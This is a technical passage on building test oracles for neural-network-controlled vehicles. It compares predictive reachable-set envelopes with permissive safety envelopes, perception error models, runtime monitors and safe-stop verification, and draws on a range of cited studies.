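A faster computer can handle a larger network, but it can't correct an automaton that describes the network wrongly. Hybrid automata usually assume that small changes of state have small effects within a mode. They also assume that commands depend only on the modelled state, that inputs are a few physical quantities, that disturbances stay within fixed bounds and follow no pattern, and that the controller stays the same between tests. Neural components can break all of these assumptions. The predictive envelope then becomes so wide that faulty runs pass, or it excludes normal driving behaviour, so fault-free runs fail.

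### Small changes with large effects

Two cars that start braking 10 cm apart, at the same speed and equally hard, are still 10 cm apart when they stop. Set propagation relies on nearby states staying close in this way.

Many learned planners score each possible manoeuvre and carry out the highest-scoring one. Suppose a car approaches a slower one at a gap of *g* metres. Its network scores a lane change at 0.5 + 0.01(*g* − 30) and braking at 0.5 − 0.01(*g* − 30). Both scores change smoothly with *g* and tie at 30 m. The car changes lanes at 30.1 m and brakes at 29.9 m, so a 20 cm difference in the gap puts it in a different lane a few seconds later.

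The distance at which the scores tie acts as a guard that is missing from the engineer's automaton. If the automaton allows lane changes only above 35 m, a car that changes lanes at 32 m leaves the envelope, and the oracle raises a false alarm if the manoeuvre was safe. The tie distance can also depend on quantities the automaton omits. If a dark image lowers the lane-change score by 0.1, the scores tie at 35 m instead of 30 m.

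If the engineer allowed both manoeuvres at any gap from 20 to 50 m, the oracle would miss other faults. When the two manoeuvres are nearly tied, measurement noise can flip the choice from one cycle to the next, so the car begins a lane change, abandons it and begins again. This run passes if the envelope merges the two branches.

For a small network, a verification program can find the missing guard by computing the range of the difference between the two scores over the current set of states. If that range includes zero, both manoeuvres are possible and the program follows each as a separate branch, so it has more branches to compute. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) mentions earlier work that checks in a similar way which actions a network can choose in a region of states.

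Smooth functions also cause trouble if they are steep. Lützow and colleagues found this when they fitted their model of an industrial robot, where the cause was joint friction rather than a neural network. Their friction model contains the term tanh(20*x*), where *x* is a joint's speed. This term rises from −0.96 to 0.96 as *x* goes from −0.1 to 0.1 rad/s.

Their method bounds the error of its linear approximation using the second derivative, which reaches about 308 for tanh(20*x*). If the speed may be anywhere within 0.1 rad/s of zero, the error bound is ½ · 308 · 0.1², or about 1.5. If it may be anywhere within 1 rad/s, the bound is 154, although tanh(20*x*) always lies between −1 and 1. The error bound widens the range of speeds at the next step, which increases the next error bound.

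In the robot model fitted for simulation conformance, the error bounds diverged over several steps. Lützow and colleagues left uncertainty in the motor torques out of the other two models because it would have made their bounds diverge too. The bounds for these two models still diverged on one of the 50 sets of recordings.

A tanh neuron with an input weight of 20 computes the same function, so this error bound would fail for it too. ReLU neurons don't meet the method's requirements, because it needs second derivatives and ReLU has a kink at zero. Tools built for networks need not diverge, since they can use the limits on a tanh neuron's output. Lützow and colleagues also recommend tighter error bounds as the remedy. Without tighter bounds, an oracle with a diverging envelope raises no false alarms, but only because it passes every run.

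### Commands that depend on the past

The step-by-step check described earlier needs a state that captures everything relevant about the past. For a vehicle, position, speed and a few other quantities may be enough. But many neural components keep a memory of earlier inputs, so two cars with the same position and speed can receive different commands.

*Trackers* are a common example. A tracker combines the detections from successive images into a list of objects, so that a car ahead doesn't vanish from the list whenever the detector misses it once. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers an automated car approaching a stopped car. Its tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. After eight misses, the automated car may be exactly where it would have been without any, but one more miss now removes the stopped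 car from the tracker's list.

When the detector finds an object again after its track was lost, the system may treat it as a new obstacle, which interferes with the calculation of its speed, according to *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) measured the effect by making the vehicle ahead disappear from perception. On highways, disappearances of more than 0.4 s led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the reappearing vehicle as new and began to brake 0.6 s late on average.

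An extra 0.6 s would raise the reaction time in the braking example from 0.2–0.6 s to 0.8–1.2 s. Every car with this delay would leave the envelope, and the oracle should report this as a fault. But if an engineer fits a model without memory to runs that include lost tracks, the envelope accepts late reactions whatever their cause.

Designers often add memory to make a system steadier, but it can also cause the oracle to raise false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) describes a network that warns of risky situations. During 30 minutes of normal driving in CARLA, the network gave false warnings in 8.29% of frames, and a filter that suppresses brief fluctuations reduced this to 0.98%. Such a filter may also keep a warning active for a moment after the danger has passed. If the car stays slow then, a model without memory would predict that it should speed up, and the oracle would fail the run.

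Adding the memory to the state fixes this. For the tracker, a counter of consecutive misses is enough, and a hybrid automaton can easily represent one. The small network in the brake experiment is also simple, since its memory is the last ten commanded and measured pressures. A *recurrent network*, which passes a list of numbers from each step to the next, is much harder. The tester knows how the network updates these numbers, but there may be hundreds of them, and each adds a variable to the reachability problem.

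The tester also has to know what the memory contains at the start. Resetting it before each test settles this, but the test then doesn't cover a car that has already been driving for an hour.

### Replacing the camera

A camera image depends on the car's position, but also on the weather, the lighting and the colour of every object in view. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of real-world images a system might encounter. To compute an envelope, an engineer therefore has to replace either the camera alone or both the camera and the network that interprets its images.

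Katz and colleagues replaced the camera of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway with an image generator. They trained the generator on 10,000 pictures from a 200 m stretch of one runway in a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Two of its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and the other two represent variation such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gave a network with these four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

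They then divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. For headings within 10 degrees of straight, it also gets close to the middle within 16 s.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. One generator that Katz and colleagues tried seemed to produce only views between the centre-line dashes. An envelope based on it could omit the controller's behaviour when a dash is in view, and a normal run could then fail the test. They measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce, and chose a generator that did better on this measure. The measure can't reveal conditions missing from the training images, and they left other weather and times of day to future work.

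In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) applied the idea to emergency braking in CARLA. A car travelling at up to 30 m/s starts up to 60 m from a stationary obstacle. A network estimates the distance from 32-by-32-pixel images, and a learned controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. The researchers divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and tried to prove that the car stops in time from each one. The table also shows how closely each generator reproduces new images, measured by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

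| Images and verification method | Structural similarity | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, earlier method | 0.449 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, new method | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new generator and method | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A tester can learn little about the controller from most of the crashes, because the model car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s². That is too little for any controller to avoid the obstacle from about 32% of the starting states.

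The proof with grey images decides every cell, a clear advance on the earlier method, which left 38% undecided. But its generator reproduces the scene poorly. The colour generator is much more faithful, though the researchers had so far analysed only three of its undecided cells. No formal guarantee connects either generator to the simulated camera, let alone to a real one.

For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's original distance estimator with a simpler network. The original uses *attention*, a mechanism that lets a network combine information from distant parts of an image, and verification tools still bound attention poorly. In about 10 GPU-hours, the new method proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network, but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17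 m compared with 0.38 m for the simpler network.

### Replacing the camera and the network

A *perception error model* skips the image altogether. According to *CoPEM* (2022), it takes the true state of the surroundings and returns what the perception system would report, for example by shifting an object or removing it from the list. If *y* is a true quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, the controller receives

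*ŷ* = *y* + *v*,

where *v* is the perception error. If the engineer can bound *v*, the set of possible inputs to the controller is the Minkowski sum of the set of true values and the set of errors. The computation then has to handle one distance instead of thousands of pixels.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues measured such errors for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that guides aircraft along taxiways. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), they ran it on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often each combination of true and estimated class occurred. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network reported this correctly 67.5% of the time, but reported a heading to the left 30.4% of the time and to the right 2.1% of the time.

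These frequencies replace both the camera and the network in a simple model of the moving aircraft. A standard program could then compute, in less than 0.1 s, the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within 30 steps. The size of the error model depends only on the number of output classes, so a much larger network would be no harder to analyse.

For a reachable-set oracle, the engineer would keep every estimate that is possible for a given true position and ignore the frequencies. But an estimate that never occurred in the data may still be possible. None of the 398 images from the far left of the taxiway produced an estimate on the right. Even if the images were a fair sample, the true rate of this error could be as high as 0.75% (with 95% confidence), so an envelope that excludes it could be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for their results, but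 left out errors that never occurred in the data.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) aims for models that contain the true perception behaviour, using ranges of probabilities instead of single values. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a *perception contract*, a bound meant to contain the network's errors over a stated range of conditions. Earlier work used such contracts to prove that a car stays in its lane. But engineers can only check the contract against recorded data, so the proof depends on the bound being correct.

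### Errors that persist

Reachability programs usually let a disturbance take any value within its bounds at every moment. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats perception error this way and looks for the worst sequence of errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead draw a new error at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the aircraft's current state.

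Real perception errors tend to last. A low sun or a dirty lens affects many images in a row. *TRIM* (2026) found evidence of this in recordings of real traffic, where a monitor that used a sequence of a detector's internal signals recognised missed objects better than an otherwise matched monitor that used one frame at a time.

In the lane-keeping example from the previous section, the car commands a sideways speed every half second equal to minus its estimated offset in metres. Suppose this estimate is wrong by up to 0.3 m. If the error stays at 0.3 m, the car settles 0.3 m from the middle of the lane. If each cycle draws a new error evenly from −0.3 to 0.3 m, the errors partly cancel, and the car is more than 0.25 m from the middle less than 1% of the time. A probabilistic tube based on independent errors would therefore be too narrow if the error persists. A reachable set that allows the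 full range of errors at every step extends to 0.3 m, so it covers the persistent error.

The difference is much greater for missed objects. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* describes misses with a chain of two states, "detected" and "missed", and tests average durations of up to 10 s. Suppose a detector processes 20 images a second and misses an object in 10% of them. In the tracker example, a crash takes 14 misses in a row. If misses are independent, the probability of missing the object in any given 14 images is 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. If each run of misses lasts half a second on average, each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and the probability for 14 consecutive images is 0.1 · 0.9¹³, or about 2.5%.

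Two detectors with the same error rate can therefore affect driving very differently. *PEM* (2023) makes a similar point with two vehicles, one detected erratically but with short gaps and the other with longer gaps. The effect of an error also depends on the traffic situation. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) rates errors by the braking or steering they might require, or by the speed a car might lose to a phantom object. In two real driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the chosen thresholds.

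If an engineer applies the worst error from any scene to every scene, the envelope covers persistent errors but can become very wide. Akinwande and colleagues did something similar with lighting. They fixed it within each training run, but their verification lets it change freely every 0.05 s. The resulting sets cover constant lighting, but they also cover lighting that flickers between dusk and noon.

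Separate error bounds for different conditions can reduce this excess. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, tried this on Mountain Car, a control problem with a weak car between two hills. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, and its errors were much larger in some positions than in others. The researchers divided the track into regions and used conformal prediction to bound the error in each region separately, while keeping a 95% guarantee for the whole run.

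With seven regions, the total width of the reachable sets was 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best method that varied the bound over time. Verification took 256 hours instead of 48, because sets that straddle the border between two regions split into branches. With only two or three regions, the sets were wider than those of the best time-based method. So using regions is worthwhile only if the regions follow the pattern of the errors closely enough.

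The vehicle's state doesn't include conditions such as fog, so *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate perception model for each environmental condition. This handles errors that cluster in known conditions, but someone has to list those conditions in advance. If low sun is missing from the list, the models may not cover the errors it causes.

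### Retraining

An engineer can change one rule of a hand-written controller, such as how hard it brakes on wet roads, without changing its behavior on dry roads. A neural network uses the same weights for most inputs, so training it on new examples of wet roads can also change how it drives on dry ones. Often nobody can tell from the new weights where the behavior has changed.

A small change can affect every run. Suppose retraining adds 0.1 m/s to every sideways command of the small lane-keeping network. The car now settles 10 cm to the left of the lane's middle instead of returning to it. After five cycles it is 7 to 13 cm to the left, wherever in the allowed range it started. The exact envelope of the old network extends only 3 cm to either side, so an accurate oracle fails every run, although the car is driving well. The over-approximated envelope from the same example extends to 24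 cm, so every run passes and the tester doesn't learn of the change.

The safe repair is to tie each envelope to one version of the network and compute a new one after retraining. How much work this takes depends on what the model replaced:

- An image generator that replaces only the camera can remain in use, because it doesn't contain the network. Akinwande and colleagues trained theirs on images alone. But the proof has to be repeated, and 1,043 GPU-hours is about six weeks on a single GPU.
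- An error model that replaces the camera and the network describes the old network's mistakes. For TaxiNet, engineers could run the new version on the same 11,108 images and count again, which is cheap.
- Bounds fitted to complete runs need new runs, because a retrained controller may drive the car into different states.

Updating the old bounds with one new run, as in the brake experiment, is not enough here because that run covers the new network's behavior in only one situation. A perception model can also become invalid in new surroundings, even if the network stays the same. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a separate step that checks the safety guarantee against data from the setting where the system will operate. Testers could repeat such a check after every retraining.

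### Too wide or wrong

Some of these failures, such as diverging error bounds, flickering light and a single worst-case error for every scene, make the envelope too wide. The envelope still contains everything the car can do, so a failed run still indicates a fault and safety proofs remain valid, but the test misses more faults. The engineer can detect the problem before the first test by comparing the envelope with the width of the lane, and can often reduce it with finer sets or more computing time.

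Other failures make the envelope invalid. A guard or memory left out of the model, an image the generator can't produce, errors wrongly treated as independent, or a retrained network can all lead to behavior outside the envelope. A failed run may then mean only that the model is wrong, and a gap between the envelope and an obstacle no longer proves that the car is safe. More computing time only makes the program compute the wrong set more precisely. A wrong envelope can also be tight enough to look reliable, so the tester needs new runs under realistic conditions to find the error.

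One envelope can have both problems. If an engineer allows a perception error of 0.3 m everywhere, but the real error is at most 0.1 m in clear weather and 0.5 m in low sun, the envelope is too wide in clear weather and too narrow in low sun. Raising the bound to 0.5 m makes the envelope valid in both conditions, but the oracle then misses even more faults in clear weather.

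## Can the envelope state what is permitted instead of predicting what will happen?

Computing a predictive envelope requires knowing what the controller will do, so the envelope can be invalid if the network is retrained, receives an unfamiliar image or has memory that the model omits. A *permissive envelope* instead contains the states from which the car can still avoid a collision, along with the actions that keep it in such states. The oracle fails any controller that leaves this envelope. The tester computes it from the car's brakes, the road and the traffic rules, without the network's weights or recordings of its driving, so she can keep using it when the network changes.

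### How much room the braking car needs

Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. Its controller chooses a new command at least once every 0.6 s, and the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² whenever it asks for full braking. If it chooses to keep its speed, its next chance to brake may come 0.6 s later. By then the car has travelled 0.6*v* metres, and it may need another *v*²/(2 · 6) metres to stop. Keeping the speed is therefore safe only if the gap to the obstacle is at least

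0.6*v* + *v*²/12.

At 20 m/s this is 12 + 33.3 = 45.3 m, which equals the furthest stopping point in the original braking example because the worst case is the same.

Other actions need more or less room. If the controller chooses an acceleration *a* (negative for braking), the car covers 0.6*v* + 0.18*a* metres in 0.6 s and then has to stop from a speed of *v* + 0.6*a*.

| Action chosen at 20 m/s | Smallest permitted gap |
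|---|---|
| Full braking (6 m/s² or more) | 33.3 m |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 37.1 m |
| Constant speed | 45.3 m |
| Accelerating at 2 m/s² | 49.8 m |

A controller that obeys this rule never hits the obstacle, however long it drives. After any permitted action, the gap at the next decision is still at least *v*²/12, so full braking will stop the car in time. The same reasoning applies at every later decision. Set propagation, by contrast, guarantees safety only for the duration of the test.

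In two example runs, the car approaches at 20 m/s and stops 10 m before the obstacle. In the first, it starts braking 60 m away, at 4 m/s². This run passes because the car always has more room than the rule requires. In the second, the car keeps its speed until it is 30 m away and then brakes at 10 m/s². Getting from 45.3 m to 30 m takes 0.77 s, so the controller made at least one decision on the way. This run fails because the controller kept going when it should have braked. If the brakes had managed only the guaranteed 6 m/s², the car would have hit the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h.

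Both runs would pass a rule against collisions but fail an envelope of predicted braking between 6 and 8 m/s², the first only because the car braked more gently than predicted.

Random variation inside the permitted region does not cause a test failure. A stochastic policy that starts braking 60 m away and draws a new rate between 4 and 8 m/s² every tenth of a second passes every run. Unbounded distributions are also less of a problem, because an unusual draw matters only if it takes the car out of the permitted region.

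### From a proof to an oracle

The safety argument takes a few lines when the obstacle is stationary. When the other car also moves and the brakes vary, it is easy to overlook a case, so some researchers write the model in *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for hybrid systems, and check the proof with a program called KeYmaera X. The model contains a free choice among all permitted actions instead of a particular controller, so one proof covers every controller that chooses only from these actions, on drives of any length.

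*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives monitors automatically from such models. Its example is a water tank whose controller sets the inflow at least once every ε seconds. If the level is *x* and the tank overflows at *m*, the model permits an inflow of at most (*m* − *x*)/ε. With one unit of space left and up to 2 s until the next decision, the limit is half a unit per second. The monitor checks whether the chosen inflow obeys this limit and whether the change in water level is consistent with the model.

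The second check is useful in a driving test because it helps show whether a failure comes from the controller or the vehicle. If the controller commands full braking in time but the car slows at only 5 m/s², the action was permitted but the motion doesn't fit the model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a proof about a model applies to a real machine only as far as the model is adequate. On the road, a violation of either check triggers a fallback action such as full braking. In a test, the oracle can fail the run instead. Mitsch's 2017 talk on the same method, *ModelPlex*, also presents the monitors as test oracles.

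Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, apply the method to a neural network driving on a single-lane highway. Their permitted gap has the same form as the one above, but they add the length of a car and subtract the distance the car in front needs to stop when braking as hard as it can. If that car also travels at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s², it needs at least 25 m to stop, so the gap between the two cars can shrink from 45.3 to 20.3 m. A mirrored rule requires the controlled car to be able to accelerate away from a car approaching from behind.

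Writing down the permitted actions showed, before the network was evaluated, that the proof did not apply to the default settings of the simulator, highway-env. The proof assumed that braking slows the car, but in these settings the command "brake" only lowers a target speed by one step. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s gets a new target of 15 m/s, so it speeds up. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network that could brake, coast or accelerate directly.

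They then searched for every situation in which the new network chooses a forbidden action. The search took 3.6 hours and led to 538 crashes in the default environment and 3,593 in a setting labelled "braking". Braking would have prevented at least one of these crashes. An attempt at a better network led to 4,852 and 8,713 crashes in the same two settings. These counts come from a search for unsafe cases, so they are not crash rates and do not show which network would crash more often in ordinary traffic.

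For stochastic policies, Prebet and colleagues also describe a less intrusive alternative to overriding the network. The network assigns probabilities to several actions, and a *shield* removes the forbidden ones and picks the most probable of the rest.

### Proving that a network obeys the rule

The search for forbidden actions uses a method from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024). For the braking car, it would look for any gap and speed, with the gap at least *v*²/12, at which the network chooses an action the table forbids. If there is none, the network keeps the car safe indefinitely.

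Answering this takes one analysis of the network and doesn't require following the car from cycle to cycle, so errors can't build up over hundreds of cycles as they can in a predictive envelope that includes the network. However, the rule contains terms such as *v*², and most network verifiers handle only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues enclose the curved conditions between straight pieces, run an ordinary verifier on each piece, and check every apparent violation against the exact formula. This produces either a proof that the network follows the rule or a complete list of the regions where it doesn't.

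For cruise control behind a car at constant speed, this took between 47 and 300 s, depending on the network and the approximation. A harder problem was a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft in level flight, with one case for each of eight previous pieces of advice. Two cases were safe and took about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and listing all the unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per case. In one of those regions, the network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, and the aircraft come dangerously close 6 s later.

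A third experiment shows why good test results can mislead. A network steering an airship performed very well on average, but the analysis found it unsafe in large parts of its range because of rare gusts.

The largest networks in these experiments had 270 ReLU neurons, so a proof of this kind is still far off for a network that drives from camera images. But the oracle doesn't depend on the proof, because it only checks the actions the network chose in a run, which is equally easy for a network of any size.

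### A safe stop at the end of every plan

In city traffic the car can also swerve, turn or wait, and no short formula describes all the states from which it can avoid a collision. It is enough to find one safe way out. In Althoff and Dolan, in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, the car does this while driving, in four steps:

1. The planner proposes a path with a speed for each moment.
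2. The program extends the plan with a manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop in a safe place.
3. It computes the area that the car could occupy at each moment while following the extended plan, allowing for sensor noise and disturbances, and the area that every other road user could occupy.
4. If the areas never overlap and the car stays on the road, it adopts the plan. Otherwise it keeps to the previous one, which also ends in a verified stop.

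The car brakes to a halt only if the planner repeatedly fails to find a new safe plan. A fixed safety margin around the planned path would be simpler, but no single margin works. A car can stray more than a metre from its path in an evasive manoeuvre, but even a margin of less than a metre stops it from creeping through a narrow gap between parked cars. Althoff and Dolan tried their method on a converted Cadillac SRX with a hand-written controller.

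In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff turn this into a separate safety layer between the planner and the controller. The layer checks only the plans, so it works with any planner, including a learned one. For each plan, it verifies just the first part followed by an emergency manoeuvre. Verifying the whole plan would block too much of the road, because the areas that other road users could reach grow quickly with time.

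Later work applies this scheme to other traffic situations and driving systems. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* extends it to arbitrary urban traffic. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each component that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply an emergency trajectory, which a verifier checks against the worst that other road users could do. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to make driving decisions, removes motions that could lead to a collision or break the safe-distance rule using reachable sets, and computes emergency plans in parallel.

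A tester can apply the same check to the recording of a test, checking at every planning cycle whether a safe stop was still available. She can spend hours on a computation that a car has to finish in a fraction of a second. A failed search doesn't prove that no safe stop existed, because the computed areas are too large and the program tries only some manoeuvres. The tester should also switch off the safety layer, or at least count how often it rejects a plan. Otherwise a planner that often proposes crashes could pass every test because the safety layer rejects those plans.

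### Real-time checks on a small car

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) reports the most extensive experiment with a learned controller. It uses the same kind of small racing car as the hallway experiment, mostly in simulation. Twenty times a second, a program computes the set of places the car could be during the next second if the controller's latest command stayed the same. The program has 25 ms to do this. It starts with large time steps and halves them for as long as time permits, which makes the set tighter.

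If the set touches a wall, a cone or the area that another car could reach, a safety controller takes over. It drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops when an obstacle is within half a metre. The original controller regains control after 1.5 s of commands that the program classifies as safe.

Musau and colleagues tested three controllers at speeds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m/s, with different numbers of other cars and with or without obstacles. One followed the middle of the track, one steered towards the largest gap, and one was a neural network trained on camera images to imitate the first. Each controller drove 60 one-minute runs on its own and 60 with the safety controller ready to take over.

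| Controller | Runs with a collision, alone | Runs with a collision, with safety controller |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

The check clearly helped the path follower and the network. The gap follower's collisions rose according to the study's figures, although the study reports a decrease. All ten happened in the setting with the lowest speed and the fewest cars, where every run ended in a collision. The cause is unclear. The safety controller is a slower version of the gap follower and nobody had proved it safe, so switching to it could cause collisions as well as prevent them.

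This check would make a poor oracle. The path follower crashed in all five runs at 0.5 m/s in one setting with obstacles, although the program had rated 97% of its commands safe. In another setting, the gap follower never crashed, but the program rated 36% of its commands unsafe. An oracle that fails a run at the first command rated unsafe would fail nearly all of the gap follower's runs.

The likely reason is that the program assumes the car holds its command for a full second. A car rounding a bend would hit the wall if it held its current steering, but it corrects 20 times a second. The program therefore predicts what would happen under one fixed command and doesn't check whether a collision is still avoidable. A permissive version would assume that the car holds its command for one control cycle, a twentieth of a second, and then makes the best available emergency manoeuvre.

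The opposite error is also possible, because a second without a collision doesn't guarantee that the car can avoid one afterwards. In further experiments, Musau and colleagues eliminated all collisions by looking much further ahead, but the safety controller then drove far more of the time.

### Collisions that nobody could have avoided

An *inevitable collision state* is one from which every possible action leads to a collision. About a third of the starting states in the CARLA braking experiment are of this kind. If a test begins in one, the crash provides no information about the controller.

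Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in front of the car from the original braking example, which needs between 29.0 and 45.3 m to stop. If the pedestrian is 28 m away, braking cannot prevent the collision. If she is more than 45.3 m away, a collision means that the controller or the brakes were at fault. Between 29.0 and 45.3 m, whether the car can stop in time depends on how well the brakes work that day. Being outside the permitted region therefore doesn't prove that a crash was unavoidable. To prove that, the tester needs a second calculation that uses the most favourable values and includes swerving.

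To find the cause of a collision, a tester can go back through the recording to the last decision at which the car was still inside the permitted region. If there is none, the scenario was unfair and she should discard it. If the controller chose a forbidden action at that decision, it is at fault. If it chose a permitted one and the car left the region anyway, something such as worn brakes or a driver running a red light violated an assumption of the model. Even then, the controller should brake fully while the car is outside the region, and the oracle can fail a run in which it doesn't, whether or not braking would have prevented the collision.

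Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoid unfair scenarios from the start. They calculate from a car's acceleration and braking which starting positions and speeds leave it at least one safe course of action, and test close to that limit, so any failure is avoidable. The method exposed accidents and traffic violations in all four open-source driving systems they tested, including Apollo. Most of the accidents happened when a car approached a junction or merge carefully and then overestimated its ability to get across.

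The distinction also matters legally. German law requires automated cars to have a system that avoids and reduces damage, with special rules for unavoidable damage. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, conclude that someone has to determine formally which collisions are avoidable. They warn against a car that prepares for an impact instead of avoiding it while it still can.

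### What other road users might do

Every permitted region depends on assumptions about how other road users behave, and critics can object that these are too cautious or too lenient. If the tester allows for everything a nearby car could physically do, including swerving across the centre line, no state is permitted on an ordinary country road. If she assumes that everyone behaves well, the region includes states that are dangerous when someone doesn't.

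The safe gap behind another car depends heavily on how quickly we assume that car can stop. With both cars at 20 m/s, 20.3 m is enough if the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If it can brake at 10 m/s², the gap has to be 25.3 m. If it might hit a fallen tree and stop instantly, the gap has to be 45.3 m, which few drivers leave.

The usual compromise is *legal safety*, which requires that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. Pek and colleagues assume, for example, that nobody drives backwards or changes into an oncoming lane. Once a road user breaks a rule, the program drops that assumption for that road user only. This helps with a driver who is already weaving but not with one who first swerves half a second before the crash. A car that passes the test could therefore still be in a collision, but it would not be to blame.

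Engineers can reduce the part of the excess caution that comes from the computation or the choice of emergency manoeuvre. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a coarse, cautious answer and refine it while time remains. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) notes that comfortable emergency stops take longer and so make driving too cautious, and it uses a deceleration of 4 m/s². In the braking example, planning to stop at 4 m/s² would raise the necessary gap from 45.3 to 62 m.

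### When the measured state is wrong

A monitor in a car checks the state estimated from sensor data. If the obstacle is 40 m away but the network estimates 50 m, the monitor uses the same wrong distance and wrongly permits the car to keep its speed of 20 m/s. The first assumption Althoff and Dolan list is that the sensors detect every relevant road user.

This objection is serious on the road but much weaker in a simulator, where the oracle can read the true distance. The run above then correctly fails because the car kept going with less than 45.3 m of room, and the tester doesn't need to know how the network misread the image.

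On a real car, the monitor has to allow for error in the measured distance. If that error can reach 2 m, the monitor should require a measured gap of 47.3 m. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the ModelPlex monitors to systems that sensors can only partly observe. But allowing for errors can mean that the controller rarely drives. In simulations by Musau and colleagues, the camera network drove 80% of the time when the program was given the car's exact position and made no allowance for error in its model of the car. It drove 1.6% of the time when the program had to estimate the position from sensors and allow for an error of 45% in the model's parameters. No distance margin helps if the perception system fails to detect the obstacle.

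### Safe but poor driving

The permitted region, like an envelope without deadlines, accepts a car that never sets off. It also accepts one that stops 55 m before every obstacle, or that keeps speeding up and slowing down throughout its trip. Li and colleagues found overcautious driving in real systems. This driving caused no accidents but wasted road space and could cause congestion.

The permissive envelope can rule out some of this behaviour if it includes the traffic behind. A car that brakes for no reason in front of a close follower breaks Prebet and colleagues' rule for the car in front. To rule out the rest, the tester needs separate requirements on progress and comfort, like the goals that HYTEST and temporal-logic monitors check.

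The envelope also passes faults that haven't yet used up the safety margin. The two late cars from the first example were still 34 m from the obstacle when they began to brake. A car travelling at 20 m/s can stop in 33.3 m, so an oracle that checks only position and speed passes both. To catch a controller that has become slower to react, the tester still needs a specified reaction time or an envelope fitted to the previous version.
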